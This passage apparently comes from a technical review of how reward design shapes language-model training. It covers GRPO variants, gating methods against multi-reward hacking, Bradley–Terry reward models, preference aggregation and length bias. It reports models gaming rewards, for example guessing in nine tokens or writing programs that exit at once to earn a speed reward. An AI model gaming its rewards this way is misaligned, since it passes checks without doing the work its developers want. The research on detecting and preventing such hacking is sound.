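Giving channels equal influence can also stall training when they conflict. In a test on general instructions, one channel tended to favour long answers and the other rewarded answers close to a reference length. MO-GRPO left the Llama model's scores almost unchanged, which Ichihara and colleagues consider the right result when both rewards matter. In the tutoring system, if each subject always produced its average gain, the score gain would fall in exact proportion as the reading share rose. After separate normalisation, the two rewards would cancel out, and training would not change the current split even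 if that split broke the school's rule.

### When different results get the same advantage

Normalising the total also discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their sample standard deviation is 0.7071, so the advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the better response instead earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2. The mean and standard deviation double, and the advantages stay the same.

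| Totals of the two responses | Advantages after normalising the sum | Advantages after normalising each reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −1.4142 and 1.4142 |

With separate normalisation, the response that earns both rewards gets 0.7071 from each, so earning both counts more than earning one. GDPO adds the normalised rewards as MO-GRPO does, then normalises the sum again across the whole training batch. This step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add reward channels.

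Liu and colleagues first compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, in which a model must call the right software function with the right inputs. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead was 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in formatting.

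Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also separate the two cases in the table. But when Liu and colleagues tried this on the smaller model, its accuracy was 29.3% and none of its outputs had the correct format. The tool-calling results don't show how much of GDPO's gain came from preserving information, because the two rewards also had different ranges and GDPO corrects for that too.

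In the maths tests, one reward was for a correct answer and the other was for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is roughly a word or part of a word). The table shows results on AIME, a difficult maths competition.

| Model | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit: untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
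| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, but all three models were still less accurate than before training. On easier benchmarks the differences between the two methods were smaller, and GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate.

The training curves for the smallest model show that, with either method, it earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while its correctness fell. Correctness recovered better under GDPO. In the 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model often concentrates on a much easier reward regardless of its weight.

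### When one channel is easier to earn

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for symmetric rules, which treat all channels alike. A plain sum is symmetric because swapping the values of two channels doesn't change the total.

Their model has a primary reward, which is hard to earn, and an auxiliary reward, which is easy to earn. In the tutoring system, the primary reward could be 1 if the pupil later passes a test on the topic, and the auxiliary reward could be 1 if the pupil finishes the exercise. The system can set an easy exercise, a hard exercise, or something useless that earns neither reward.

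An easy exercise always earns the auxiliary reward, and with probability η it earns the primary reward as well. A hard exercise earns both with probability η. Otherwise, it earns only the primary reward with probability ρ, and nothing with probability 1 − ρ. So η measures how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ measures how reliably an attempt at the primary reward succeeds. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the averages are:

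| Exercise | Passes the test | Finishes the exercise | Average sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Hard | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

Both exercises earn both rewards with the same probability, η. In the remaining cases, the easy one always earns one reward and the hard one earns it only with probability ρ. The easy exercise therefore leads by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

A hard exercise makes a pupil about nine times as likely to pass the test, but the easy exercise still has the higher sum.

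Li and colleagues prove that if η and ρ are both below 1, idealised GRPO training on any symmetric rule that rewards success on a single channel ends up always choosing the easy action, whatever the starting policy. In one calculation, the policy starts with 45% hard exercises, 5% easy and 50% useless. The share of hard exercises rises at first, because they are much better than useless ones, so early checks would show only improvement. Easy exercises then take over, passing 99% after about 10,000 updates.

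This outcome is harmful only if people value the primary reward enough. If the true objective gives a weight of 0.9 to passing the test and 0.1 to finishing, a hard exercise is worth 0.83 and an easy one 0.19. If the school valued the two equally, easy exercises would be the right choice. Li and colleagues call it multi-reward hacking when every policy that maximises the combined reward has a lower true reward than some policy with a lower combined reward. This can happen even when each channel fairly measures something people want, because the problem comes from how the rewards are combined.

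Lowering the weight of the auxiliary reward is less effective under GRPO, because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards. If training followed the average reward exactly, any auxiliary weight below ρ times the primary weight would make the hard exercise win. Under GRPO, in a group of eight exercises where no pupil passes the test and one finishes, the exercise that was finished has an advantage of 2.65 however small the auxiliary weight. Such groups are common when the primary task is difficult. With η = 0, ρ = 0.3 and a policy that starts with 60% easy exercises, the easy ones took over at every auxiliary weight the researchers tried, down to a thousandth of the primary weight.

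### Crediting the easy reward only after the hard one

Gating gives credit for the auxiliary reward only if the response also earns the primary one. Li and colleagues use the formula

reward = P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ),

where P and A are the primary and auxiliary rewards, each 0 or 1, and λ sets the size of the bonus for earning both. With λ = 1, a response that misses the primary reward gets 0, one that earns only the primary reward gets 0.5, and one that earns both gets 1. In the tutoring example, the easy exercise then averages 0.10 and the hard one 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505. They prove that idealised GRPO training then settles on the hard action from any starting policy, for any positive λ, as long as ρ is above zero and η is below 1.

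The group of four answers shows the difference between the methods.

| Response | Normalising the sum | Normalising each channel | Gating, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but long | −1.00 | −1.15 | −0.30 |
| Correct and short (two responses) | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.90 |
| Wrong but short | −1.00 | −1.15 | −1.51 |

Only gating ranks the long correct answer above the wrong one. Separate normalisation doesn't help here, because the two channels have the same spread.

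Li and colleagues' full method, trust-anchored gating (TAG), includes a test for choosing the primary channel, called the anchor. They train a copy of the model on each channel alone for 300 steps and measure how far it moves from the starting model, using KL divergence per token. The channel that moves the model least becomes the anchor. The idea is that the starting model almost never takes a shortcut, such as guessing an answer without any reasoning, so learning one requires a large change. In their main tests, the auxiliary channel moved the model between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did. However, a channel that moves the model only slightly may still be a poor measure of what people want. Designers who already know which attribute matters most can gate on it directly.

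Gating is older than TAG. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that gives a length bonus only to correct responses, and Liu and colleagues recommend conditioning the easier reward on the harder one. A gated reward still scores each response separately, so it can't keep the tutoring system at 40% reading.

### Tests on language models

Li and colleagues trained several models on difficult maths problems, with correctness as the primary reward. They added an auxiliary reward for answers under 200 tokens in one setting and for a negative final answer in the other. The second reward was deliberately flawed, since only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table gives pass@4 for Qwen3-4B, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts.

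| Training | Pass@4 with brevity reward | Mean length in tokens | Pass@4 with negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 auxiliary | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

With equal weights and a brevity reward, the model stopped reasoning and guessed. It still did better than the untrained model, probably because the 512-token response limit would have cut off many of the untrained model's answers. Compared with training on correctness alone, TAG made responses 44% shorter and lowered pass@4 by about 5 percentage points.

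Giving the auxiliary reward a low weight did not reliably stop the model from favouring it. A weight of 0.1 on negative answers did little harm to Qwen3-4B, but in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to almost entirely negative answers. With equal weights, the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B kept its accuracy for most of a run and then fell to 4.4%, while TAG reached 71.1%.

The results for programming were similar. When Qwen3-4B earned an extra reward for any program that finished within 3 milliseconds, faster than any correct program could, it learned to write programs that exited immediately. Its pass@4 fell to 0.108 with equal weights, compared with 0.585 for TAG and 0.593 for correctness alone.

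Li and colleagues also tried a KL penalty on the maths problems. At β = 0.01 the models still collapsed, and at β = 1 they hardly learned anything. Both Qwen models also collapsed in the maths tests under a constrained method with a multiplier.

One result fits the theory less neatly. When the researchers rewarded only answers that were both correct and short, Qwen3-4B still ended up guessing in nine tokens, with a pass@4 of 0.219, even though short wrong answers got no reward, as under gating. Long correct answers also got no reward under this rule, so an occasional lucky guess may have been the easiest way to get any. The partial credit for correct answers that miss the auxiliary goal therefore seems to be an important part of gating.

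### Whether separate normalisation is a cure

Ichihara and colleagues present separate normalisation as a remedy for reward hacking, but their method, MO-GRPO, collapsed in all the Qwen tests by Li and colleagues. Part of the explanation is that separate normalisation stops a reward from dominating because of its spread, but doesn't make a difficult reward easier to earn. In the translation test, readability had the larger spread and was also easy to exploit, so reducing its influence helped with both problems.

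Normalising each reward separately can even favour a rare shortcut. Suppose that out of eight answers, six are correct and long, one is wrong and long, and one is wrong and short. Under a plain sum, the short answer and the six correct ones all earn 1 point and have an advantage of 0.38. After separate normalisation, the short wrong answer has an advantage of 0.91 and the correct ones only 0.20. Brevity is rare in this group, so the brevity reward has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it inflates the reward for being short. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, MO-GRPO reached 99% easy actions in about 7,200 updates, faster than GRPO.

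When the two rewards are more compatible, responses aimed at the primary reward also earn the auxiliary one fairly often, so the shortcut is no longer clearly better. The proof about symmetric rules doesn't cover MO-GRPO, because its advantages depend on more than the total reward. In calculations with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO could keep the hard action if η was above about 0.18 and the hard action was already common. At η = 0.2, GRPO still switched to the easy action from a starting point where MO-GRPO did not.

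This may explain why GDPO's maths results were so much better. Its 4,000-token limit left room for reasoning, and the trained models could solve many problems within it. With the 200-token limit, Qwen3-4B trained on correctness alone was both correct and within the limit only 12% of the time. The two sets of experiments also used different models and problems, so the length limit may not be the only reason.

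Li and colleagues didn't test GDPO itself, which has the extra normalisation across the batch. *What Broke & Why* (2026) includes brief logs of four GDPO variants, none of which beat a baseline with a gated scalar reward. This is weak evidence, since one variant crashed or was unstable and another, which was itself gated, ran out of memory.

Liu and colleagues disagree with the October paper less than the name of their method, GDPO, suggests. They also found that an easy reward can dominate at any weight, and combined GDPO with gating. With GDPO and a gated length reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. With plain GRPO and gating, accuracy was 53.3%. Gating also made the weights more useful, because lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the share of long answers.

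### What gating costs

Gating reduces the pressure to satisfy the easier attribute. In the same AIME test, it raised the share of GDPO answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. A school with a strict limit would not accept that trade-off. Rewarding brevity can also still lower accuracy under gating. On Llama-3.1-8B with a 128-token target, TAG had an accuracy of 62.7%, compared with 76.6% when only correctness was rewarded. The plain sum did not collapse there and stayed between 55% and 62%, so gating had only a small advantage.

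If every response in a group is wrong, a gated reward gives them all zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This could be a problem early in training. Before the tool-calling training, for example, the smaller model used the correct format less than 5% of the time. A format reward that depended on a correct tool call would give the model no credit for getting the format right before it could make correct calls.

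The opposite problem appears once a model has mastered a task. If every response is correct, only the auxiliary reward can rank them, and normalisation turns tiny differences into large advantages. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with GDPO and a gated auxiliary reward. In a group of eight correct responses, one with an auxiliary score 0.01 lower than the rest gets a combined score of −2.47. In another group, where half the responses are wrong, each wrong one gets −1.87. A correct response can therefore be penalised more for a trivial difference in length than a wrong response is for its error.

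In the CONCUR paper's experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, removing the gated rewards raised the maths score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3. CONCUR, the method the paper proposes, keeps the gated rewards but adjusts their normalised scores. A response with a higher primary reward can no longer get a lower auxiliary score, and responses with a perfect primary reward all get the same auxiliary score. On three models, CONCUR had a higher average score than seven other methods.

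In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) do the opposite and use a second reward to distinguish between correct answers. An AI judge scored the quality of the reasoning in each maths solution. When they trained only on this score, the model wrote longer and longer solutions, and accuracy eventually fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps. Multiplying the quality score by correctness, a form of gating, prevented the collapse. But the best accuracy was 46.7%, barely above the 46.3% from correctness alone. Tan and colleagues attribute the small gain to the difference between right and wrong answers outweighing differences in quality.

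PAPO normalises correctness over the whole group and quality only among the correct answers, then adds the two. Its best accuracy was 51.3%. When a reward based on length replaced the quality score, accuracy peaked at 47.0% and later fell to 40.5%. This suggests that PAPO can be reconciled with CONCUR, because ranking correct answers can help if the second reward measures something that improves the work, which a reward based on length often doesn't do.

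Developers can also reduce a reward's influence once the model has nearly mastered it. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) multiply each reward's weight by the share of that reward the model still fails to earn, raised to a power γ. With γ = 1, if responses earn 95% of the brevity reward and 40% of the correctness reward, the weights are multiplied by 0.05 and 0.6. The method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 maths comparisons, but each setting had only one training run. It reacts only after the model has started earning the easy reward, and Wang, Chen and colleagues didn't test it on the collapses that Li and colleagues describe.

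Most of the evidence for gating comes from maths and programming, where a program can check the primary reward. Li and colleagues invented their auxiliary rewards for the experiments, and their proofs cover only two channels with values of 0 or 1. In their one test with three channels (correctness, brevity and negative answers), TAG kept 90% of the accuracy of correctness-only training on Qwen3-4B, while the plain sum kept about 4%. Tan and colleagues haven't tested PAPO on agents that use tools or work over many steps, or with learned reward models.

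TAG also requires one attribute to be primary. A chat assistant may have to be both accurate and safe, and neither attribute can simply serve as a bonus for the other. Li and colleagues leave the case of several primary rewards to future work.

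## Reward models learned from human comparisons

Gating works best when a program can check the most important attribute. No program can check whether an answer about chest pain is cautious enough, so developers rely on a reward model trained on people's comparisons. Someone comparing two answers may consider accuracy, tone, length and safety, but records only which answer they prefer. Nobody decides how much weight the fitted score gives to each attribute or to each person's judgement.

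### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two responses to a prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every prediction unchanged, because the predictions depend only on differences between scores.

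Suppose 60% of people prefer a cautious answer to a medical question and 40% prefer a direct one. The best-fitting reward is higher for the cautious answer by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. This gap matches the split in opinion accurately, but policy training with a small β exaggerates it, as it did for the teachers who chose reading in 40% of comparisons. The table assumes an even reference policy and includes an example with a 51 to 49 split from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024).

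| KL penalty | Majority answer's share if 51% prefer it | If 60% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 51% | 60% |
| β = 0.1 | 60% | 98% |
| β = 0.01 | 98% | almost 100% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

At β = 0.1, a disagreement about proportions has become a verdict, even though the reward model made no error.

Setting β to 1 preserves the split only if the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, which it seldom does. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and found that the reference model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability. They suspect the cause is length, since each extra token generally lowers a response's probability.

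Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, which makes it optimal for the trained model to match the reward model's proportions. Their practical version keeps a KL-style penalty for responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. With β = 1, this version reduced the KL divergence between the trained model's proportions and the reward model's only from 2.23 to 1.57.

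### Several kinds of people in one score

A 60/40 split in favor of caution can arise because 60% of people firmly want it, or because everyone wavers and picks it 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry fit is the same in both cases. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who made the comparison or which instructions they followed.

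When human comparisons depend on hidden context, a reward model's fitted scores provably rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that responses that win more often get higher scores. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate must equal its actual one, because otherwise moving its score up or down would improve the fit. A higher predicted win rate requires a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every response any score.

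*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the result with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Across everyone's pairwise preferences, red wins 7 times, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest score although three of the five people rank blue first.

The Bradley–Terry scores for this example are about 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the trained model picks red about 95% of the time. Green is nobody's first choice, but if the comparisons had not included it, blue would have scored higher than red.

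Language models can produce many near-copies of one answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of copies in the comparison data can likewise change the scores. They also say that the Borda count favours broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower group. That can produce reasonable compromises, but critics say it rewards bland answers. Many developers instead take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. In the colour example this puts blue first but discards the 60 to 40 margin.

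Real reward models have to generalise from features of the text, so they can't score every response independently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises a result by Ge and colleagues: when scores are weighted sums of features, a Bradley–Terry fit can rank one response above another even if everyone prefers the other. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that a suitable reweighting of the training loss prevents this.

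Comparisons also don't measure how much a choice matters to someone. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point each in wasted time when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 50 points each. Mentioning it has an average benefit of 9.2 points per user, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out.

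Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of responses by average benefit from comparisons alone. Recovery is possible in some cases, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every response. They acknowledge that following average benefit has its own danger, because it gives more influence to people with extreme preferences.

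### Two objectives in one dataset

Hidden context can also be the attribute that people were judging. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some comparisons are of which answer is more helpful and others of which is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on the two combined, then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

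| Training data and method | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, low end of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The combined model gives the harmful answer the higher score in a quarter of cases. Nobody chose this rate, which results from the mix of comparisons and how far apart the answers are on each attribute. These figures come from the reward models' scores, not from the behaviour of chatbots trained on them.

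The last row uses distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible scores for each response. A response that is very helpful but harmful gets a wide range, because it scores well in comparisons about helpfulness and badly in comparisons about harm. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its range roughly halved the jailbreak rate and lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points. The method doesn't need labels showing which comparisons were about harm. However, using the bottom 1% is itself a decision about how much weight to give the less favourable judgement.

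### When a minority wants something different

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, study what a single reward does to a group whose preferences differ from everyone else's. The fitted reward model matches the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. They compare the policy trained on it with the policy that would be best for one group, and measure the difference by that group's own reward, including the KL penalty. Their "impossibility result" says that this gap is at least

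[λ / (64β²L)] × ε(1 − η) / D².

Here η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and λ, L and D are constants that depend on the model. The minimum gap grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

The name overstates the result somewhat. If two groups want different things, no single policy can be best for both, however many rewards the developers use. The bound adds to this by showing that, under a single reward, a small group should expect to lose more.

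Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews using comparisons in which the more positive text won 80% of the time and the shorter text won 20% of the time. The model wrote very positive reviews but did not follow the preference for brevity. In another experiment, they used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences and varied the ratio between the groups.

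| Majority to minority | Reward model's accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

The reward model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance when the ratio of majority to minority was 2 to 1, and worse than chance when it was 10 to 1.

MaxMin-RLHF, an alternative to using a single reward model, sorts users into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the policy to raise whichever group's reward is lowest. In a test with two groups, its model beat the untrained model 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. A model trained with a single reward, fitted to both groups in equal numbers, won 56.0% and 52.0% of the time. The test used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, so the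 differences are uncertain.

Helping the worst-off group is also a value judgement, since a developer could just as well maximise the average or guarantee each group a minimum. MaxMin-RLHF makes that judgement explicit. With a single reward model, the balance between groups depends on how many comparisons each group happens to supply.

### Many weightings fit the same data

Even if everyone had the same preferences, the comparisons might not reveal how much weight they give each attribute. Suppose the reward is a × quality + b × length, with length in hundreds of words. In every recorded pair, one answer is 1 point better and 100 words longer, and people choose it 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry fit requires a reward gap of 1 between the two answers, so any weights with a + b = 1 fit perfectly. The last column shows the effect of adding 300 words of padding that don't improve the answer.

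| Weight on quality (a) | Weight on length (b) | Gap in the recorded pairs | Change in score from padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | +1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +3 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |

Statisticians call such weights non-identifiable. All four reward models would get the same accuracy on held-out comparisons of the same kind, and more such comparisons wouldn't distinguish them. But policy training explores other kinds of response, where the four models reward very different behaviour.

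Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that nobody can separate the effects of two perfectly correlated features, and that separating strongly correlated ones takes large amounts of data. They add that chatbot users often both write the prompts and judge the answers. Medical experts, for example, may ask more specialised questions and also prefer more technical answers. A reward model could then learn that specialised questions call for technical answers, when the preference actually depends on who is asking.

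Experiments have found the same gap between a reward model's accuracy and the behaviour it produces. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports that in simulated control tasks, learned rewards predicted held-out preferences well but produced poor policies, and gave those policies higher scores than policies trained on the true reward. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models for language models could have similar accuracy on familiar data but give very different rewards during policy training.

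Averaging an ensemble of reward models reduces errors that differ between them but can't remove errors they share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles still allowed some reward hacking for this reason. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when the models share a bias, enlarging the ensemble leads to the policy that maximizes the biased average reward.

A more direct solution is to collect comparisons that break the correlation. In the example, suppose people also compared pairs in which the better answer was 100 words shorter. The gap in those pairs would be a − b, which together with a + b = 1 would determine both weights. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes this approach for robots, with questions that focus on the features that earlier data left undetermined. This approach works only if the relevant feature is on the list of candidates.

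### Length bias from 2023 to 2026

Length is the best-documented case of a reward model giving weight to the wrong attribute. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. On WebGPT, a set of long answers to general questions, training lengthened the average response from 100 to 230 tokens. To measure improvement apart from length, they compared responses of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a dataset of conversations and 53% on one of technical questions.

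They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward. On the other two datasets, the length formula did slightly better than the learned reward. AI models judged these comparisons and may have favoured long answers, so the results may partly reflect that bias.

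The bias in the original data was small. People preferred the longer WebGPT answer in only 55.7% of pairs, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that reward models struggle to learn from most comparisons and rely on a few easy ones in which the longer answer wins. Balancing the data by length produced shorter and better answers to technical questions, but it left most of the correlation in place for conversations and reduced accuracy on WebGPT almost to chance.

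*ODIN* (2024) gave the reward model two outputs, or heads, whose sum had to predict people's choices. Training pushed one head to correlate with response length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. *ODIN* then discarded the length head and trained the policy on the other one. This nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and gave better results than tuning a length penalty.

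In later tests, ODIN wasn't enough to stop reward hacking. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a policy with an ODIN reward on prompts unlike those in the reward model's data. The policy's score from a separate, more reliable reward model fell during reinforcement learning. Discarding the length head also assumes length has no value of its own, but a longer answer sometimes contains more useful information.

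By 2026 the length bias had reversed in some models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct answer. The shorter correct answers averaged 171 words and the wordier ones 477. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or wordy.

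All five models showed a significant bias. The oldest design did no better than chance at picking the correct answer when the answers had similar lengths, but usually picked it when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, sometimes picked a short wrong answer over a long correct one. In terms of the earlier table, their weight on length had gone from positive to negative. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias in both directions by removing the component of the model's internal representation that distinguishes wordy answers from concise ones.

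*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text as other such features. The problem can also arise without a model learned from comparisons. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which studies how suppressing one bias can shift training towards another, cites a test with grading checklists. Items that checked whether something was present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer responses satisfied more of them.

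### Separate scores for separate attributes

A multi-attribute reward model gives each response several scores, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. One large network usually turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, and a small head for each attribute converts the list into a score. People or AI judges rate responses on each attribute, and training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings.

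Policy training still needs a scalar reward, so a rule has to combine the attribute scores. The simplest rule takes their mean. Another uses a gating network, a small additional network that sets a weight for each attribute.

Attribute ratings are expensive to collect, so models trained on them often have little data and score responses less accurately than Bradley–Terry models. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained attribute heads and a Bradley–Terry head on one shared network, using 40,000 pairwise comparisons and about 20,000 responses with attribute ratings. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model's attribute heads rose from 66.0 to 79.9, and that of a smaller model's Bradley–Terry head rose from 64.2 to 71.0.

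The proposed explanation is that the ratings teach the shared network finer distinctions between responses, while the more plentiful comparisons teach it which responses are better overall. Joint training also used more data than training on either type alone, which probably accounts for some of the gain. When a policy was trained against the joint model, its score from a separate reward model kept rising, whereas with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward that score eventually fell. Because the separate model was also learned, it could have missed errors it shared with the model used in training.

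A policy can get a high mean score across several attributes by improving one and neglecting another, although Zhang and colleagues argue that it can't get a high total this way. Suppose the cautious medical answer scores 4 for safety and 1 for directness, and the direct answer scores 2 and 4. The direct answer wins with a mean of 3, against 2.5 for the cautious one. If safety has weight w and directness has weight 1 − w, the cautious answer wins only when w is above 0.6.

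With separate heads, a developer can see that the direct answer scores 2 points lower on safety and 3 points higher on directness, but someone still has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues trained their gating network on pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, so the comparisons determine the weight of each objective. Developers can inspect these weights, but the weights still depend on who made the comparisons and which answers they saw.

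## Testing a reward before training

Developers can find some faults in a reward without training anything. They can describe two outcomes that people rank easily, calculate the reward for each, and see whether the better outcome scores higher. The calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic if the reward is hand-written. To test a learned reward model, developers need pairs of responses that differ in only one attribute.

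### Eight checks for hand-written rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight checks and applied them to 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving systems. They studied ten of the papers closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Failure means | Finding or example from driving |
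|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of a result | Fault | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Preference orderings | A worse run scores higher than a better one | Fault | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Indifference points | The reward tolerates more risk than people would | Fault | The other 2 of 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | A trained system keeps doing something bad that earns reward | Fault | A racing car that always tried to stay in the middle of the track |
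| Missing attributes | No term covers a result that people care about | Warning | For example, passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same result | Warning | For example, a crash penalty and a repair bill |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusted the reward until the trained system looked good | Warning | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Researchers don't state the full reward, discount factor, time step or stopping rules | Warning | 9 of 10 papers |

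Designers use reward shaping to help a system learn faster, adding or subtracting points to steer it towards behaviour they expect to be useful. One of the papers subtracted points for every lane change, which also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged, but none of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed this guarantee.

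Knox and colleagues object to adjusting a reward by trial and error, even though designers could catch a disastrous policy this way, because it fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training. They suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward, and the system can then find behaviour that nobody saw during the adjustments. They accept changes to a reward when designers have learned something about what they want by watching the system.

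The loophole check requires observing a trained system, but the other seven checks require only the reward and an account of how the designers wrote it.

### Comparing two outcomes

People who can't put a number on a drive can often say which of two drives was better, and the preference-ordering check relies on this. Write G for the return of a whole run. If people agree that run B is better than run A, the reward passes only if

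G(A) < G(B).

A single pair that breaks this rule proves that the reward is faulty but doesn't measure how serious the fault is, although a strong preference for B suggests a serious one.

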